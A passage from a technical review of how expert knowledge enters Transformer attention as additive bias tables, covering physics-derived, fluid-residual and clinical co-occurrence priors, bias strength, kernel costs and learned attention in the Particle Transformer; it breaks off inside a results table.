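AlphaFold2's domain knowledge is thus in the choice of inputs and the rules for updating pairs, not in a prior matrix that experts filled in. The bias at any layer reflects the network's current estimate of the structure, which may change in later layers. The correct structure appeared early in the network for one test protein, LmrP, but for another, Orf8, the predicted structure changed several times and settled only near the end. A plot of the bias from an early block could therefore show contacts that the final prediction does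 not contain.

### Entries derived from an equation

Zeraatkar, Podorozhny and Tešić (2026), in *Physics-Guided Transformer (PGT)*, leave none of the bias to training. Their model reconstructs a physical field, such as the temperature along a rod, from scattered measurements. Each token holds one measurement with its position and time. The bias comes from the Green's function G of the governing equation, which gives the effect at one place and time of a unit pulse at another:

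B_ij = log G(x_i − x_j, t_i − t_j)

For heat spreading through a material, G is the heat kernel, a bell curve that widens with time. Its logarithm is

B_ij = −|x_i − x_j|²/(4αΔt) − (d/2) log(4παΔt)

where Δt is the time from the key to the query, α is how fast heat spreads in the material and d is now the number of spatial dimensions. This is a log-prior in the literal sense, because the heat kernel is a probability density. If the content scores are all equal, a query averages earlier measurements in proportion to how much heat would have reached it from each.

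The table gives the bias in one dimension with α = 0.1, for keys at two distances and two ages.

| Distance from query to key | Key measured 0.05 earlier | Key measured 0.5 earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | −11.12 | −1.02 |

Among the older measurements, the near key has a bias 1.2 higher than the far one, so with equal content scores it gets 3.3 times the weight. Among the recent ones, the gap is 12.0 and the near key gets about 160,000 times the weight. The gap is larger because heat typically spreads over a distance of √(2αΔt), which is 0.32 after 0.5 time units but only 0.1 after 0.05. The older of the two distant measurements also gets about 24,000 times the weight of the recent one, because heat from the recent one hasn't had time to arrive.

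A gap of 12 is far more than content scores can usually offset early in training, so part of this table works almost like a hard mask. No bias scale softens it, because α is set by the material. A true hard mask covers measurements from the future, since heat cannot travel back in time. For waves, the mask also covers any key too far away for a wave to have reached the query. Problems without time, such as a steady electric field, have no causal mask.

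Zeraatkar and colleagues define the heat formula only for Δt above zero, so it doesn't cover two measurements taken at the same moment or a token's attention to itself. Taking the limit doesn't give a usable value, because as Δt shrinks to zero, the bias goes to minus infinity for a key at any other position and to plus infinity for a key at the same position. Whoever implements the formula has to choose other values for these entries, since the physics doesn't determine them.

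As α grows without limit, the model keeps a bias toward recent keys, so their further claim that it becomes an ordinary Transformer is not quite right. The distance term vanishes, and the part of the second term that contains α is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. But −(d/2) log Δt remains. In one dimension, a key from 0.05 earlier still gets √10, or about 3.2, times the weight of a key from 0.5 earlier. The mask on the future also stays in place.

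The recipe also assumes that G is positive, because a negative number has no logarithm. The heat kernel is always positive, but the Green's function for a steady field in two dimensions changes sign with distance, so the claim that the formula covers every family of equations needs qualification.

### A penalty for breaking an equation

PIBERT, a model that predicts the next velocity field of a flowing liquid or gas from the current one, also uses physical equations, but as a check on each token. Chakraborty and colleagues compute the attention score as

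q_i·k_j/√d − λr_j

where r_j, the residual, measures how badly the flow at key j violates the equations. It has two parts. One is the divergence, the rate at which fluid appears to be created or destroyed at a point, which should be zero if the fluid cannot be compressed. The other is the imbalance in the momentum equation. The model computes both on a grid and pools them over the patch that each token covers.

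With their λ of 0.12, a key with a residual of 5 gets e^(−0.6), or 0.55, times the weight of a key with the same content score and no residual. They prove that the total change in a row's weights is at most λ/2 times the largest residual, or 0.3 if that residual is 5. The bias is therefore mild compared with the heat kernel.

The penalty uses the key's residual because the query's residual would be the same for every score in its row and cancel in the softmax. Since the penalty depends only on the key, all rows of the bias matrix are identical. The penalty amounts to a reliability rating for each token that all queries share, whereas the other tables relate one token to another.

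It is doubtful that the residual measures reliability. The model computes it from the input, and in the main benchmarks the inputs are measurements of real flows, which obey the laws of physics, so a large residual must come from measurement noise, the coarse grid or missing quantities. The inputs lack pressure, for example, which appears in the momentum equation, so the model has to use a substitute for the full residual. Errors from a coarse grid are largest where the velocity changes sharply, such as in the wake behind a cylinder. The penalty could therefore steer attention away from the places that are hardest to predict and most informative. Chakraborty and colleagues compare PIBERT with other complete models, not with a version that lacks the penalty, so its good results don't resolve this.

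The designers acknowledge that the residual works only for incompressible flows. They would need terms for mass, momentum and energy to model a high-speed gas, and a different set of terms to model chemical reactions.

### Conditional probabilities from health records

A hospital record lists a patient's diagnoses, treatments and laboratory results for each visit, but often not which treatment the doctor ordered for which diagnosis. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Graphical Structure of Electronic Health Records with Graph Convolutional Transformer*, try to recover these links while predicting something else about the visit. The model's tokens are the codes in the record and a placeholder for the whole visit.

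The designers use two kinds of knowledge. The first is a hard mask on links that the record format rules out, such as one between two treatments. The second is a matrix P of conditional probabilities, calculated from counts in the training records. If patients with chest pain receive an electrocardiogram more often than patients with fever do, then in a visit with all three codes, the entry for chest pain and electrocardiogram is larger than the entry for fever and electrocardiogram. Links that always exist, such as the one between a diagnosis and the visit, get a preset value. The designers then rescale each row of P to sum to 1.

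P never becomes an additive bias. In the first of the model's three blocks, it replaces the attention weights altogether. Choi and colleagues did this because they had noticed that an ordinary Transformer often spread its attention evenly in the first block, apparently for lack of any clue about which links mattered. The later blocks use learned attention with the hard mask, and a penalty in the training loss keeps each block close to the one before:

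loss = prediction loss + c · [KL(P‖A₁) + KL(A₁‖A₂) + KL(A₂‖A₃)]

A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the learned attention weights of the three blocks. The first block still computes A₁, but only for the penalty. An automatic search chose the coefficient c, which sets the amount of guidance, and the best value ranged from 0.02 to 50 depending on the task.

The log-prior follows from KL(p‖π), which is infinite if the attention weights p put anything on a key that the prior π excludes. Here the order is reversed and the prior P comes first, so the penalty is large when the network gives almost no weight to a link that P supports, but small when it adds a link. For example, if P is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the network's weights A₁ are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), KL(P‖A₁) is only 0.22, even though P gives the third link no weight. The later blocks can therefore learn links that are missing from the statistics. The first block can't,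 because a weight of zero there works like a hard mask.

Choi and colleagues tested the model on 50,000 synthetic visits, whose true links they knew, and on 41,026 real stays of less than a day in American intensive care units. They compared it with a plain Transformer and with networks that replace attention with a fixed matrix, either P or random numbers. The table shows averages over five random splits of the data. The hidden diagnosis column gives accuracy, and the others give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model.

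| Model | True links (synthetic) | Specific diagnosis-treatment link (synthetic) | Hidden diagnosis (real) | Readmission (real) | Death (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Convolutional Transformer | 0.597 | 0.867 | 0.770 | 0.524 | 0.599 |
| Plain Transformer | 0.575 | 0.838 | 0.717 | 0.500 | 0.593 |
| Fixed matrix P | 0.580 | 0.844 | 0.743 | 0.499 | 0.565 |
| Fixed random matrix | 0.564 | 0.780 | 0.719 | 0.497 | 0.544 |

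The full model has the highest score in every column. Its lead is clearest for the hidden diagnosis in real records, where the standard deviation between runs was about 0.005. For predicting death, its lead over the plain Transformer is much smaller than the variation between runs. For the specific diagnosis-treatment link, a simple network that adds up the vectors of all the codes scored 0.856, and the full model's lead over it is also within the variation between runs.

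The fixed random matrix is a useful control for the fixed matrix P. P is better at finding a hidden diagnosis, so the medical statistics contain relevant information, but the two are equal at predicting readmission. The full model lacks a similar control. Testing it with random numbers in place of P would have shown how much of its advantage comes from the statistics and how much from using a fixed matrix in the first block and penalizing changes between blocks.

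Because the true links in the synthetic visits are known, Choi and colleagues could also measure how far the learned attention weights were from them, using KL divergence (lower is closer). When the task was to find the links, the divergence was 19.6 for the plain Transformer, 8.5 for P and 7.6 for the full model, so the guidance brought attention closer to the true links. But the plain Transformer scored almost as well on the task itself (0.575 against 0.597). A network can evidently make similar predictions with very different attention maps.

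Choi and colleagues also conclude that the full model improved on P in two of three tasks, but this is less certain. They note that spreading attention more evenly lowers this divergence even without better knowledge of the links. The model's attention was more evenly spread than P in both tasks where it came closer to the truth than P, and less evenly spread in the third, where it was further from the truth.

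The mask had an unplanned effect when the task was to identify a hidden diagnosis. The other diagnoses are good clues, and the plain Transformer attended mostly to them. The mask forbids links between diagnoses, so the full model attended heavily to the placeholder for the visit, which could still carry information about the other diagnoses. The mask correctly describes how doctors order treatments, but this prediction depended on the other diagnoses. The attention map therefore shows a large weight on a token with no medical meaning.

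### What can go wrong with each kind of table

The constructions differ most in how much of the table training can change. The table below starts with those that leave it the least.

| Model | Source of the knowledge | How the model gets an entry | What training can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-Guided Transformer | Heat equation | Fixed formula, from position and time | Nothing |
| PIBERT | Equations of fluid flow | Fixed formula, from the input field | Nothing |
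| Graph Convolutional Transformer | Counts in the training records | Fixed probabilities, looked up for each visit | Nothing in P, but later blocks can depart from it |
| Graphormer | Bond diagram | Path length and bond features, for each molecule | The number for each path length and the bond weights |
| Particle Transformer | Energy and momentum | Four formulas, for each pair | The encoder that turns them into a bias |
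| AlphaFold2 | Related sequences and known structures | Learned vector for each pair, revised in every block | Almost everything except the form of the updates |

A table from a database may be incomplete. A zero can mean that researchers looked for a relation and found none, or that nobody has looked. The harm from a missing relation depends on how the zero enters the formula. If related pairs get a bias of 1 and all others 0, a key whose relation is undiscovered gets less attention weight than an otherwise equal related key, but only by a factor of e, about 2.7. In a log-prior, however, the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the missing entry becomes a hard mask that training cannot undo. The catalogue of gene links behind scTransformer carries this risk by design.

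The usual remedy is to replace zeros with a small positive number, but the size of that number matters a great deal. Suppose a known relation has a prior of 0.25. If the floor for unknown relations is 0.0025, a key with an unknown relation needs a content score 4.6 higher to overcome the difference. If the floor is one billionth, which a programmer might choose just to avoid an error, the score must be 19.3 higher, so the bias is effectively a hard mask.

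A formula can call for the logarithm of zero even when no data are missing. In the Particle Transformer, a particle's distance from itself is zero, so the logarithms of Δ and k_T are undefined on the diagonal of the table. The consequences are milder there because a learned encoder comes between the logarithm and the attention score, and it can turn whatever number the programmer substitutes into a harmless bias.

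Co-occurrence statistics have a different weakness: they inherit the faults of the data. Choi and colleagues counted P from the training records alone to prevent leakage from the test set, but this also means that P contains no knowledge from outside those records. If the hospitals in the sample routinely gave a drug out of habit or for billing reasons, P would encode that practice as a medical relation. A prior of this kind cannot correct accidental correlations in the training data, which is the main thing Milia and colleagues want a prior to do.

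The counts are also sparse. The intensive care records contain 3,093 diagnosis codes and 2,132 treatment codes, which makes 6.6 million possible pairs. About 33,000 training visits, with an average of eight diagnoses and five treatments, provide roughly 1.3 million pairs, or one for every five possible ones. Most entries must therefore be zero or rest on a handful of patients. If a diagnosis occurs only once, the estimated probability is 1 for every treatment that patient received. AlphaFold2 also relies on correlations, and it has little data to draw them from when a protein has few known relatives. But its correlations have a physical cause, and the network can revise a bad first estimate.

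Finally, a bias can be right on average but wrong in a particular case. P gives the same probability of an electrocardiogram given chest pain for a child as for a 70-year-old. Graphormer gives all pairs at the same distance the same b, whatever the atoms are. Zeraatkar and colleagues apply the heat kernel to fluid flow past a cylinder, where the current carries disturbances downstream. The kernel spreads equally in all directions, so upstream and downstream measurements at the same distance and age get the same bias. The bias still reduced the error considerably in this test, perhaps because nearby measurements are useful in any flow and the content scores can supply the direction.

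SParTA's summary of the jet and AlphaFold2's revised vectors address this problem by putting the context into the bias, but they make the table harder to check. Anyone can recompute an entry of the heat kernel with a calculator, and a doctor can look up a suspicious probability in P. To find the bias that the Particle Transformer gives to a pair of particles, a physicist has to run the trained encoder, and the result combines what physicists know with what the network learned from the jets.

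## How strong should the bias be, and where should it act?

Experts usually supply relations but not their strengths. A bond diagram shows which atoms share a bond, but not whether a bond should add 0.1 or 10 to an attention score. The bias scale λ sets that number, so it largely determines how the knowledge affects the model.

Suppose a query has 100 keys, and the prior matrix has an entry of 1 for ten related keys and 0 for the rest. If all content scores are equal, the related keys together get 10e^λ/(10e^λ + 90) of the attention weight. An unrelated key still gets more weight than a related one if its content score is more than λ higher. The last column of the table gives the chance of this for a random pair, assuming independent, normally distributed content scores with a standard deviation of 1, roughly as in an untrained network.

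| λ | Weight on the ten related keys | Chance that an unrelated key beats a related one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 47% |
| 1 | 23% | 24% |
| 3 | 69% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 94% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 99.96% | less than one in a trillion |

At λ = 0.1 the model is almost an ordinary Transformer, and at λ = 10 the bias acts as a hard mask. The useful range is in between, where the bias is about as large as the typical difference between two content scores.

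That range depends on the spread of the content scores and the length of the input. If training triples the spread, a λ of 3 leaves an unrelated key the same 24% chance that a λ of 1 did at the start. Longer inputs dilute the prior. With 1,000 keys, of which ten are related, a λ of 3 gives the related keys 17% of the weight instead of 69%, because there are now 11 times as many unrelated ones. Raising λ by log 11, or 2.4, restores the 69%. Similarly, Litman and Guo prove that when a prior favours a single key and the content scores are weak, that key's advantage needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length to hold its weight steady.

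### Standardising and clipping the matrix

A table in arbitrary units, such as metres of altitude, has no natural λ. Atri therefore standardises the table by subtracting its mean, dividing by its standard deviation and clipping the result to between −4 and 4. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the attention weights, since a constant cancels in the softmax. The division gives the table the same spread as untrained content scores. Clipping limits the difference between two biases to 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1.

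Standardising can backfire if the table is sparse. For a table of ones and zeros in which a fraction p of pairs are related, it sets the gap between related and unrelated pairs to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The gap is 2 if half the pairs are related, 3.3 if a tenth are and 10 if only one in a hundred is. Standardising a sparse catalogue of gene links would therefore turn it into almost a hard mask, even if nobody intended that. Clipping the standardised values at 4 reduces the gap of 10 to 4.1, which still means odds of 60 to 1. A log-prior already has a scale. Dividing the logarithm of the heat kernel by its standard deviation would raise every probability to some power, and the result would no longer describe how heat spreads in the material.

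Atri's own prior comes from the network rather than experts. Each layer assigns every token a degree of membership in a few groups, four in the main configuration. The method covers the text with four overlapping blocks, which stretch as the text gets longer. It then matches the groups to the blocks where their tokens tend to occur. The bias for a query and a key is high if the query's group matches the block that contains the key. Because the blocks stretch, the same groups yield a table of biases for 512 or 768 tokens, which is why Atri calls the prior length-aware. The method averages the table over a batch of texts, so a finished model can store one table per length and reuse it.

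Two further controls set the bias's strength. A schedule raises it from zero to full strength over roughly the first 1,200 of 8,030 training steps, so it cannot dominate the content scores early on. A learned temperature divides the standardised table. The published code keeps this temperature between 0.6 and 1.6 (equivalent to a λ between about 0.6 and 1.7), so training can weaken the bias but cannot remove or reverse it.

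There is little evidence that the prior itself helps. The validation loss on WikiText-2 fell from 5.850 to 5.246 over the course of Atri's changes, but the first drop, of 0.31, came from adding the prior and a mixture of text lengths together. The last drop, from 5.455 to 5.246, is between two runs that differ both in text length and in whether the network's parameters were averaged over selected epochs. One table lists this drop as the effect of the averaging, and another lists it as the effect of longer texts.

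### Before or after the division by √d

The bias has a weaker effect if it is added before the division by √d than after, because the division shrinks it along with the dot product. In a head with 64 components, a prior of 7 to 1 has a log-odds of 1.95, which the division reduces to 0.24, or odds of only 1.3 to 1. The effect also depends on the size of the head, so a λ tuned for 64 components is too weak for 128. A learned λ can grow to make up for the division, but its training signal is smaller by the same factor.

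Adding the bias after the division, as in softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B), avoids this. GOAT, a model Litman and Guo presented at ICML 2026, achieves the same result inside the dot product. It splits each head's query and key into content and position components. Standard software takes the dot product of the full vectors and divides it by √d, where d is the total number of components. GOAT cancels this division for the positional score by first multiplying the positional part of the query by √d. It also multiplies the content part by √(d/d_c), where d_c is the number of content components, so that the content score is divided by √d_c as usual.

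The positional part has two terms. One is a sum of waves in the offset between two tokens:

Σ_r [α_r cos(ω_r(i − j)) + β_r sin(ω_r(i − j))]

The frequencies ω_r are fixed, while α_r and β_r are learned. Each wave uses two components, because the cosine or sine of a difference splits into products of one factor for i and one for j. Litman and Guo prove that any prior that depends only on the offset, stays bounded at every distance and fits into a fixed number of components must be a constant plus a sum of such waves. The other term is a learned bias for each key position. It provides an attention sink, which is a token, often the first in the text, that receives weight when nothing is relevant to the query. With four waves, the whole prior, including padding, uses ten of a head's 64 components and leaves 54 for content.

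To test GOAT at scale, Litman and Guo trained two language models with 1.23 billion parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens, one with GOAT and one with rotary encoding. The table shows their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better).

| Text length | Rotary encoding | GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 20.82 | 20.75 |
| 4,000 tokens | 28.53 | 21.04 |
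| 8,000 tokens | 89.45 | 22.69 |
| 16,000 tokens | 417.43 | 24.77 |

GOAT and rotary encoding perform about equally at the training length, but only GOAT still works on texts eight times as long. Rotary encoding is a weak baseline for this test because it performs badly at lengths not seen in training. ALiBi, the distance-proportional penalty introduced in *Train Short, Test Long*, handles longer texts well, but Litman and Guo compared it with GOAT only in models a tenth of the size. In those models, GOAT's perplexity at the training length was 1.55 lower than ALiBi's. GOAT also used less peak memory than rotary encoding in a model of human DNA, 1.83 gigabytes compared with 2.86. All these results concern a prior on position that the network learned. They show that an additive term at full strength can work in a large model, but a fixed table of expert knowledge might behave differently.

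### A fixed or a learned λ

Some designers fix the strength in advance. PIBERT sets λ to 0.12, and the heat kernel has its own scale. A fixed strength can still vary between heads. In the eight-head version of ALiBi, the penalty per token of distance ranges from 1/2 in the steepest head to 1/256 in the gentlest. A key 100 tokens back gets a bias of −50 in the steepest head, which is practically a hard mask, and −0.4 in the gentlest. Litman and Guo attribute ALiBi's trouble retrieving facts from far back in a long text to the steep heads.

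The alternative is to let training set λ. For one query, the derivative of the loss with respect to λ is

−Σ_j p_j (u_j − ū) M_j

where M_j is the prior matrix's entry for key j, and u_j is again the rate at which the loss would fall if that key received more weight. This is minus the covariance between usefulness and prior entry, with the attention weights as probabilities. Training therefore raises λ if the keys with high entries are more useful than the query's average key, and lowers it if they are less useful.

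A single λ for the whole model receives the sum of this signal over every query, head and layer. If one head would do best with a λ of 2 and another with −2, the shared value may settle near zero and suit neither head. Separate values avoid this and add very few parameters. In the model by Jenson and colleagues, each head in each layer learns its own bias, a sum of five bell curves in geographic distance and three in time, each with a learned height and width. With six layers of four heads, these biases account for 384 of the model's roughly 500,000 parameters. Adding more curves per head helped little. Going from one curve to three improved the loss on one synthetic task from −0.28 to −0.32 and made no difference on simulated epidemics, and ten curves were no better than three on either.

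Many designers start a learned λ at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it would without the bias. This suits a pretrained network, because adding the bias changes none of its predictions until training moves λ. The prior then gains influence only if it helps reduce the training loss. The drawback is that a network trained from scratch gets no help from the prior at the start, when its content scores are mostly noise and a good prior would help most.

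If a learned encoder produces the table, the encoder receives no training signal while λ is zero. If the encoder's output also starts at zero, neither λ nor the encoder can learn, because the derivative with respect to each of λ and the output contains the other as a factor. Either λ or the encoder's output therefore has to start at a nonzero value.

The starting point made little difference in GOAT. Litman and Guo measured perplexities at the training length of 35.52 with a start at zero, 35.54 with a random start and 35.56 with a start that imitates ALiBi. At four times that length, the perplexities were 38.64, 38.88 and 38.48. However, these models learned from four billion tokens of text, and a few hundred labelled patients might not be enough to correct a bad starting value of λ.

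### Reading a learned λ

The strength of the prior depends on the units of its table as well as on the learned λ. A λ of 0.5 is negligible for a table whose entries differ by 0.2, but close to a hard mask for altitude differences in the hundreds of metres. A better measure is λ times the standard deviation of the table's entries within a row, divided by the standard deviation of the content scores in the same row. When the table has learned parts, only the complete bias term can be interpreted. For example, Jenson and colleagues multiply their sum of bell curves by a further learned weight, and doubling that weight while halving the height of every curve leaves the model unchanged.

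If λ is near zero, the head makes little direct use of the prior matrix. If training has also converged, the covariance in the derivative is near zero, so the matrix does not predict which keys should get more attention than the content scores already give them. The knowledge behind the matrix may still matter, because the content scores may duplicate it. A shared λ may also be near zero because some heads would benefit from a positive bias and others from a negative one, and a low learning rate or a penalty on large parameters may have kept λ small. A simple check is to retrain with λ fixed at a larger value. If predictions improve, the prior was useful and the original training had left λ too small.

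If the bias is a table of distances, a negative λ is expected, because large entries mark unrelated pairs. If it is a table of relations, a negative λ means that the bias gives related keys less weight than their content scores alone would. The head may still favour those keys. For example, if the content scores put a bonded atom 2 points ahead and λ is −1, the atom is still 1 point ahead, and the bias has only corrected an exaggerated preference. Or the head may attend elsewhere, for example because earlier layers have already mixed the neighbours' information into each atom and adding it again helps little. Distinguishing these two cases requires checking the attention weights as well as λ.

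A large positive λ also needs a control. Training the same model with a randomised prior shows how far λ grows when the table contains no knowledge.

Litman and Guo report the total amplitude of the waves in each of the 704 heads of GOAT's larger model, which is the closest thing to a survey of learned strengths. The amplitude ranges from 0.14 to 3.99, with a mean of 1.09, and exceeds 1 in 287 heads. The model uses position heavily in some heads and hardly at all in others, which a single shared λ would not have allowed. GOAT is also easier to interpret than most models, because the token vectors in its first layer contain no information about position, so the content scores there cannot duplicate the prior. This kind of duplication is possible in a molecule model that receives bond features as input.

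### Early layers or all of them

Graphormer and AlphaFold2 add their biases throughout the network. Xia and colleagues altered only BERT's first layer, and Choi and colleagues used their conditional probabilities directly only in the first block. A good reason to start early is that in the first layer a token still stands for one atom, word or diagnosis, which is what the experts' table describes. In later layers, each token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so it is less clear that a relation between two atoms should govern how their vectors attend to each other. But a bias towards direct neighbours passes information only one step along the bonds if it is applied in a single layer, and repeating it in more layers lets information travel further.

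An early study of local context in translation tested the question directly. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Localness for Self-Attention Networks*, added a bias in the shape of a bell curve:

G_ij = −(j − P_i)²/(2σ_i²)

The network predicts a centre P_i and a window from each query, and σ_i is half the window. The bias is zero at the centre and negative everywhere else. With a window of ten words, a word 5 places from the centre keeps 0.61 of its unnormalised weight, a word 10 places away keeps 0.14, and a word 20 places away keeps about 0.0003. The bias is therefore weak near the centre and almost a hard mask further out, and the width of the window controls its strength.

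On Chinese-to-English validation data, the model scored 22.59 BLEU without the bias, 23.13 with it in all six encoder layers, 23.22 with it in only the upper three, and 23.29 with it in only the lower three. Yang and colleagues conclude that lower layers benefit more from local context. However, the placements differ by at most 0.16 BLEU, with one score for each, so the result is better evidence for having the bias than for any particular placement. The number of heads made a clearer difference. The bias added 0.70 BLEU to a model with eight heads but only 0.13 to one with a single head. Yang and colleagues suggest that a single head captures less of the wider sentence when it concentrates on one region, while eight heads can cover different regions.

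The learned windows grew wider with depth, so the bias weakened in higher layers. The first layer was an exception and also had wide windows. Yang and colleagues argue that word vectors contain no context at that point, so the network first needs an overview of the whole sentence.

GOAT's prior also weakens between the first and last layers, but without this exception. In the first layer, the mean amplitude is 2.04 and 28 of the 32 heads exceed 1. In the last, the mean is 0.70 and only five heads exceed 1. The first layers may differ because the translation model also received word positions in its input vectors, while GOAT's first layer can learn word order only through the prior. What a bias should do in a given layer thus depends on what else supplies the same information. Both models deal with word order, though, and we don't yet know whether chemical or biological tables follow the same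 pattern.

### What the table costs in memory and time

A dense bias has one entry for each pair of tokens, often separately for each head. This takes little memory for a molecule of 30 atoms, but with 16,384 tokens, eight heads and two bytes per entry, it takes 4.3 gigabytes per layer. If training adjusts the entries, their gradients need another table of the same size.

Ordinary attention once had the same problem, because it stored the full table of scores. FlashAttention, now the standard program for computing attention on graphics processors, avoids storing it. It computes the scores in small tiles in the processor's fast on-chip memory and keeps only a running maximum, sum and output for each query. A bias stored as a table undoes much of the benefit, because FlashAttention has to fetch every entry from the slower main memory.

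Not every kernel accepts a bias, either. *Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) lists what common kernels supported at the time. The second version of FlashAttention had built-in support for ALiBi, but the experimental third version had none. Two other kernels in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, accepted ALiBi only as a fully stored table.

One remedy is to factorise the table, as GOAT does with its waves. *FlashBias* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends this to biases in general. A table of rank R is the product of two thin matrices with R columns each. The software multiplies by the same √d and appends these columns to the queries and keys, so the ordinary dot product includes the bias. Storage falls from N² numbers to 2NR. For ALiBi, R is 2, since i − j is the dot product of (1, i) and (−j, 1). The squared distance between points in space also factorises exactly,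 into nine components in the *FlashBias* version. For a learned table that no longer changes, Wu, Guo and colleagues compute the best low-rank approximation once. For tables that depend on the input, as in AlphaFold 3, they train two small networks to predict the factors.

The savings from factorising the bias depend on the length of the input. In a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and texts of 2,048 tokens, 100 training steps took 119.3 seconds without a bias, 124.3 with ALiBi as a stored table and 121.6 with ALiBi factorised, so there was little time to save. In a model of the airflow around cars, with 8,192 points, factorising cut training memory from 12.8 to 1.46 gigabytes and the time for 100 steps from 15.4 to 4.5 seconds. With 32,186 points, only the factorised version fitted on the 40-gigabyte processor. For a protein of 1,218 residues, factorising cut the running time of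 a public reproduction of AlphaFold 3 from 26.2 to 20.9 seconds and its memory use from 18.7 to 10.4 gigabytes, with almost the same accuracy.

A bias table does not always have low rank. Wu and colleagues found heads in an image model whose tables did not compress well, and left those in full. Tables of isolated relations can be even harder to compress. If each gene is related to exactly one other, for example, the table has full rank, and no exact factorisation is smaller than the table. An approximation would blur or drop some of the links, so the model would no longer use the matrix the experts supplied.

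If a formula gives the bias entries, the kernel can compute them as needed instead of storing them. FlexAttention, built by Dong and colleagues, lets a programmer write a short function that changes a score according to its head, query and key, and compiles this function into the kernel. It ran at 0.68 to 1.43 times the speed of FlashAttention-2 on the attention variants that both support. On variants that FlashAttention lacked, it was 5.5 to 8 times as fast as PyTorch's attention with a stored mask.

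It is less suited to a bias that exists only as a table, because it still has to read the table from memory. The 2024 release that Wu and colleagues tested also had to recompile for each layer's table in the image model. One batch took 2.89 seconds, compared with 0.19 seconds with factorised tables. The release also could not train the learned distance bias in the airflow model.

Jenson and colleagues wrote their own alternative, biased scan attention, which computes the bias for each tile from the tokens' positions and recomputes it when calculating derivatives during training. On long inputs, FlexAttention was about five times faster at making predictions but 14 to 170 times slower at computing derivatives. By their estimate, training a single layer on 100,000 batches of 4,096 tokens would take half a day with their method and seven days with FlexAttention. The two run in different software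 libraries, so the timings depend on the libraries as well as the algorithms. The memory saving is easier to interpret. Their full model predicted values at more than a million locations from 100,000 observations in under a minute on a processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Storing the bias between those locations and observations would have taken 200 gigabytes per head.

None of these methods reduces the number of pairs, so computing time still grows with the square of the input length. A hard mask can reduce that time. FlexAttention divides the scores into blocks, usually 128 by 128, and skips any block in which the mask excludes every pair. A pair with an additive bias of zero is not excluded, so the kernel still has to process it. Designers working with very long inputs therefore have a computational reason to prefer a mask, even where a finite bias would make more scientific sense. With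 2,000 genes, a full table for eight heads takes only 64 megabytes per layer, so avoiding it saves little.

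## What happens to the attention patterns a model learns?

Because the content scores can learn to reinforce or counteract a bias, researchers have to inspect trained models to see how the bias affects attention. They have most closely examined the Particle Transformer, the jet classifier whose bias comes from the distance, momentum and mass of each pair of particles.

### Nearly binary attention in the Particle Transformer

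*Interpreting Transformers for Jet Tagging* (Wang, Gandrakota and colleagues, 2024) studied the published version of the model, which Qu and colleagues had trained on JetClass, a collection of 100 million simulated jets in ten classes, such as jets from a decaying Higgs boson or top quark. Almost all the attention weights are close to 0 or 1, and in each head a particle typically attends to at most one other particle. A jet contains 30 to 50 particles on average, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each particle a weight of 2 to 3%.

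In the last of these attention layers, the particles that heads attend to often make physical sense. Some top quarks produce a lepton (here an electron or a muon), which is a strong clue to the type of decay. Heads in the trained model put nearly all their weight on the lepton much more often than heads in an untrained copy. For decays into several quarks, Wang and colleagues split each jet into clumps called subjets. They found some heads that connect only particles in different subjets and others that connect only particles in the same subjet. They take this as evidence that the model learned relevant physics. The untrained copy is a weak control for the subjet result, because a head that picks one particle per query will show more extreme proportions of attention within or between subjets than a head that spreads its weight, whatever it has learned. The preference for leptons is stronger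 evidence, since the lepton is one particle among dozens.

A nearly binary map also makes the particles with tiny weights seem unimportant. Wang and colleagues tested this by letting each head use only the k highest-scoring particles.

| Particles each head may use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.770 |
| 2 | 0.798 |
| 4 | 0.825 |
| 10 | 0.851 |
| 30 | 0.860 |
| 128 (no limit) | 0.861 |

With one particle per head, the error rate rises from 14% to 23%, and the model needs about 30 particles to recover fully. The faint connections evidently carry information that the map doesn't show. But Wang and colleagues imposed the limit on a model trained without one, so some of the added error may come from the sudden change.

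### Where the binary pattern comes from

A strong enough physics bias could cause this pattern by itself. Legge, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Attention Sparse in Particle Transformer?* by comparing the size of each content score with the size of the bias for the same pair. On JetClass, the content score is almost always larger, often by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. They saw the same connections to leptons and between subjets when they plotted the content scores alone, and concluded that the binary pattern comes mainly from those scores.

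The balance differs on other data. Legge and colleagues compared four versions of the model. Some received each particle's type (such as electron or photon), and others received only its motion.

| Training data | Jets | Particle types given | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetClass, all features | 100 million | Yes | Nearly binary |
| JetClass, motion only | 100 million | No | Nearly binary |
| Quark–Gluon | 1.6 million | Yes | Nearly binary |
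| Top Landscape | 1.2 million | No | Not binary |

On Top Landscape, a standard dataset for recognising top quarks, the content scores and the bias are similar in size, and both shape the attention. Attention can become binary without particle types, as it does on the motion-only version of JetClass. Either a large dataset or particle types may be enough to make the content scores dominate. This would fit all four results, but it is only a guess because the datasets also differ in their classes. It would agree with Atri's expectation that priors matter most when data are scarce.

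The content scores produce the same sensible connections on the JetClass map without the bias, so these connections can't all be attributed to the bias. However, the plots don't show that the model could have learned them without the bias, because the content scores come from a model trained with it and may have come to duplicate part of it. Plotting the attention of a model trained without the bias would help show whether it was needed.

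### Why removing a tiny bias ruins the model

Because of the size ratio, Legge and colleagues first suggested that the bias might not be essential and that leaving it out could save a lot of computation. They then set every parameter of the trained model's bias encoder to zero and ran the model on 20 million test jets. The table compares its results with those of the original model and of a version that Qu and colleagues trained without the bias.

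| Bias during training | Bias at prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.861 |
| No | No | 0.849 |
| Yes | No | 0.405 |

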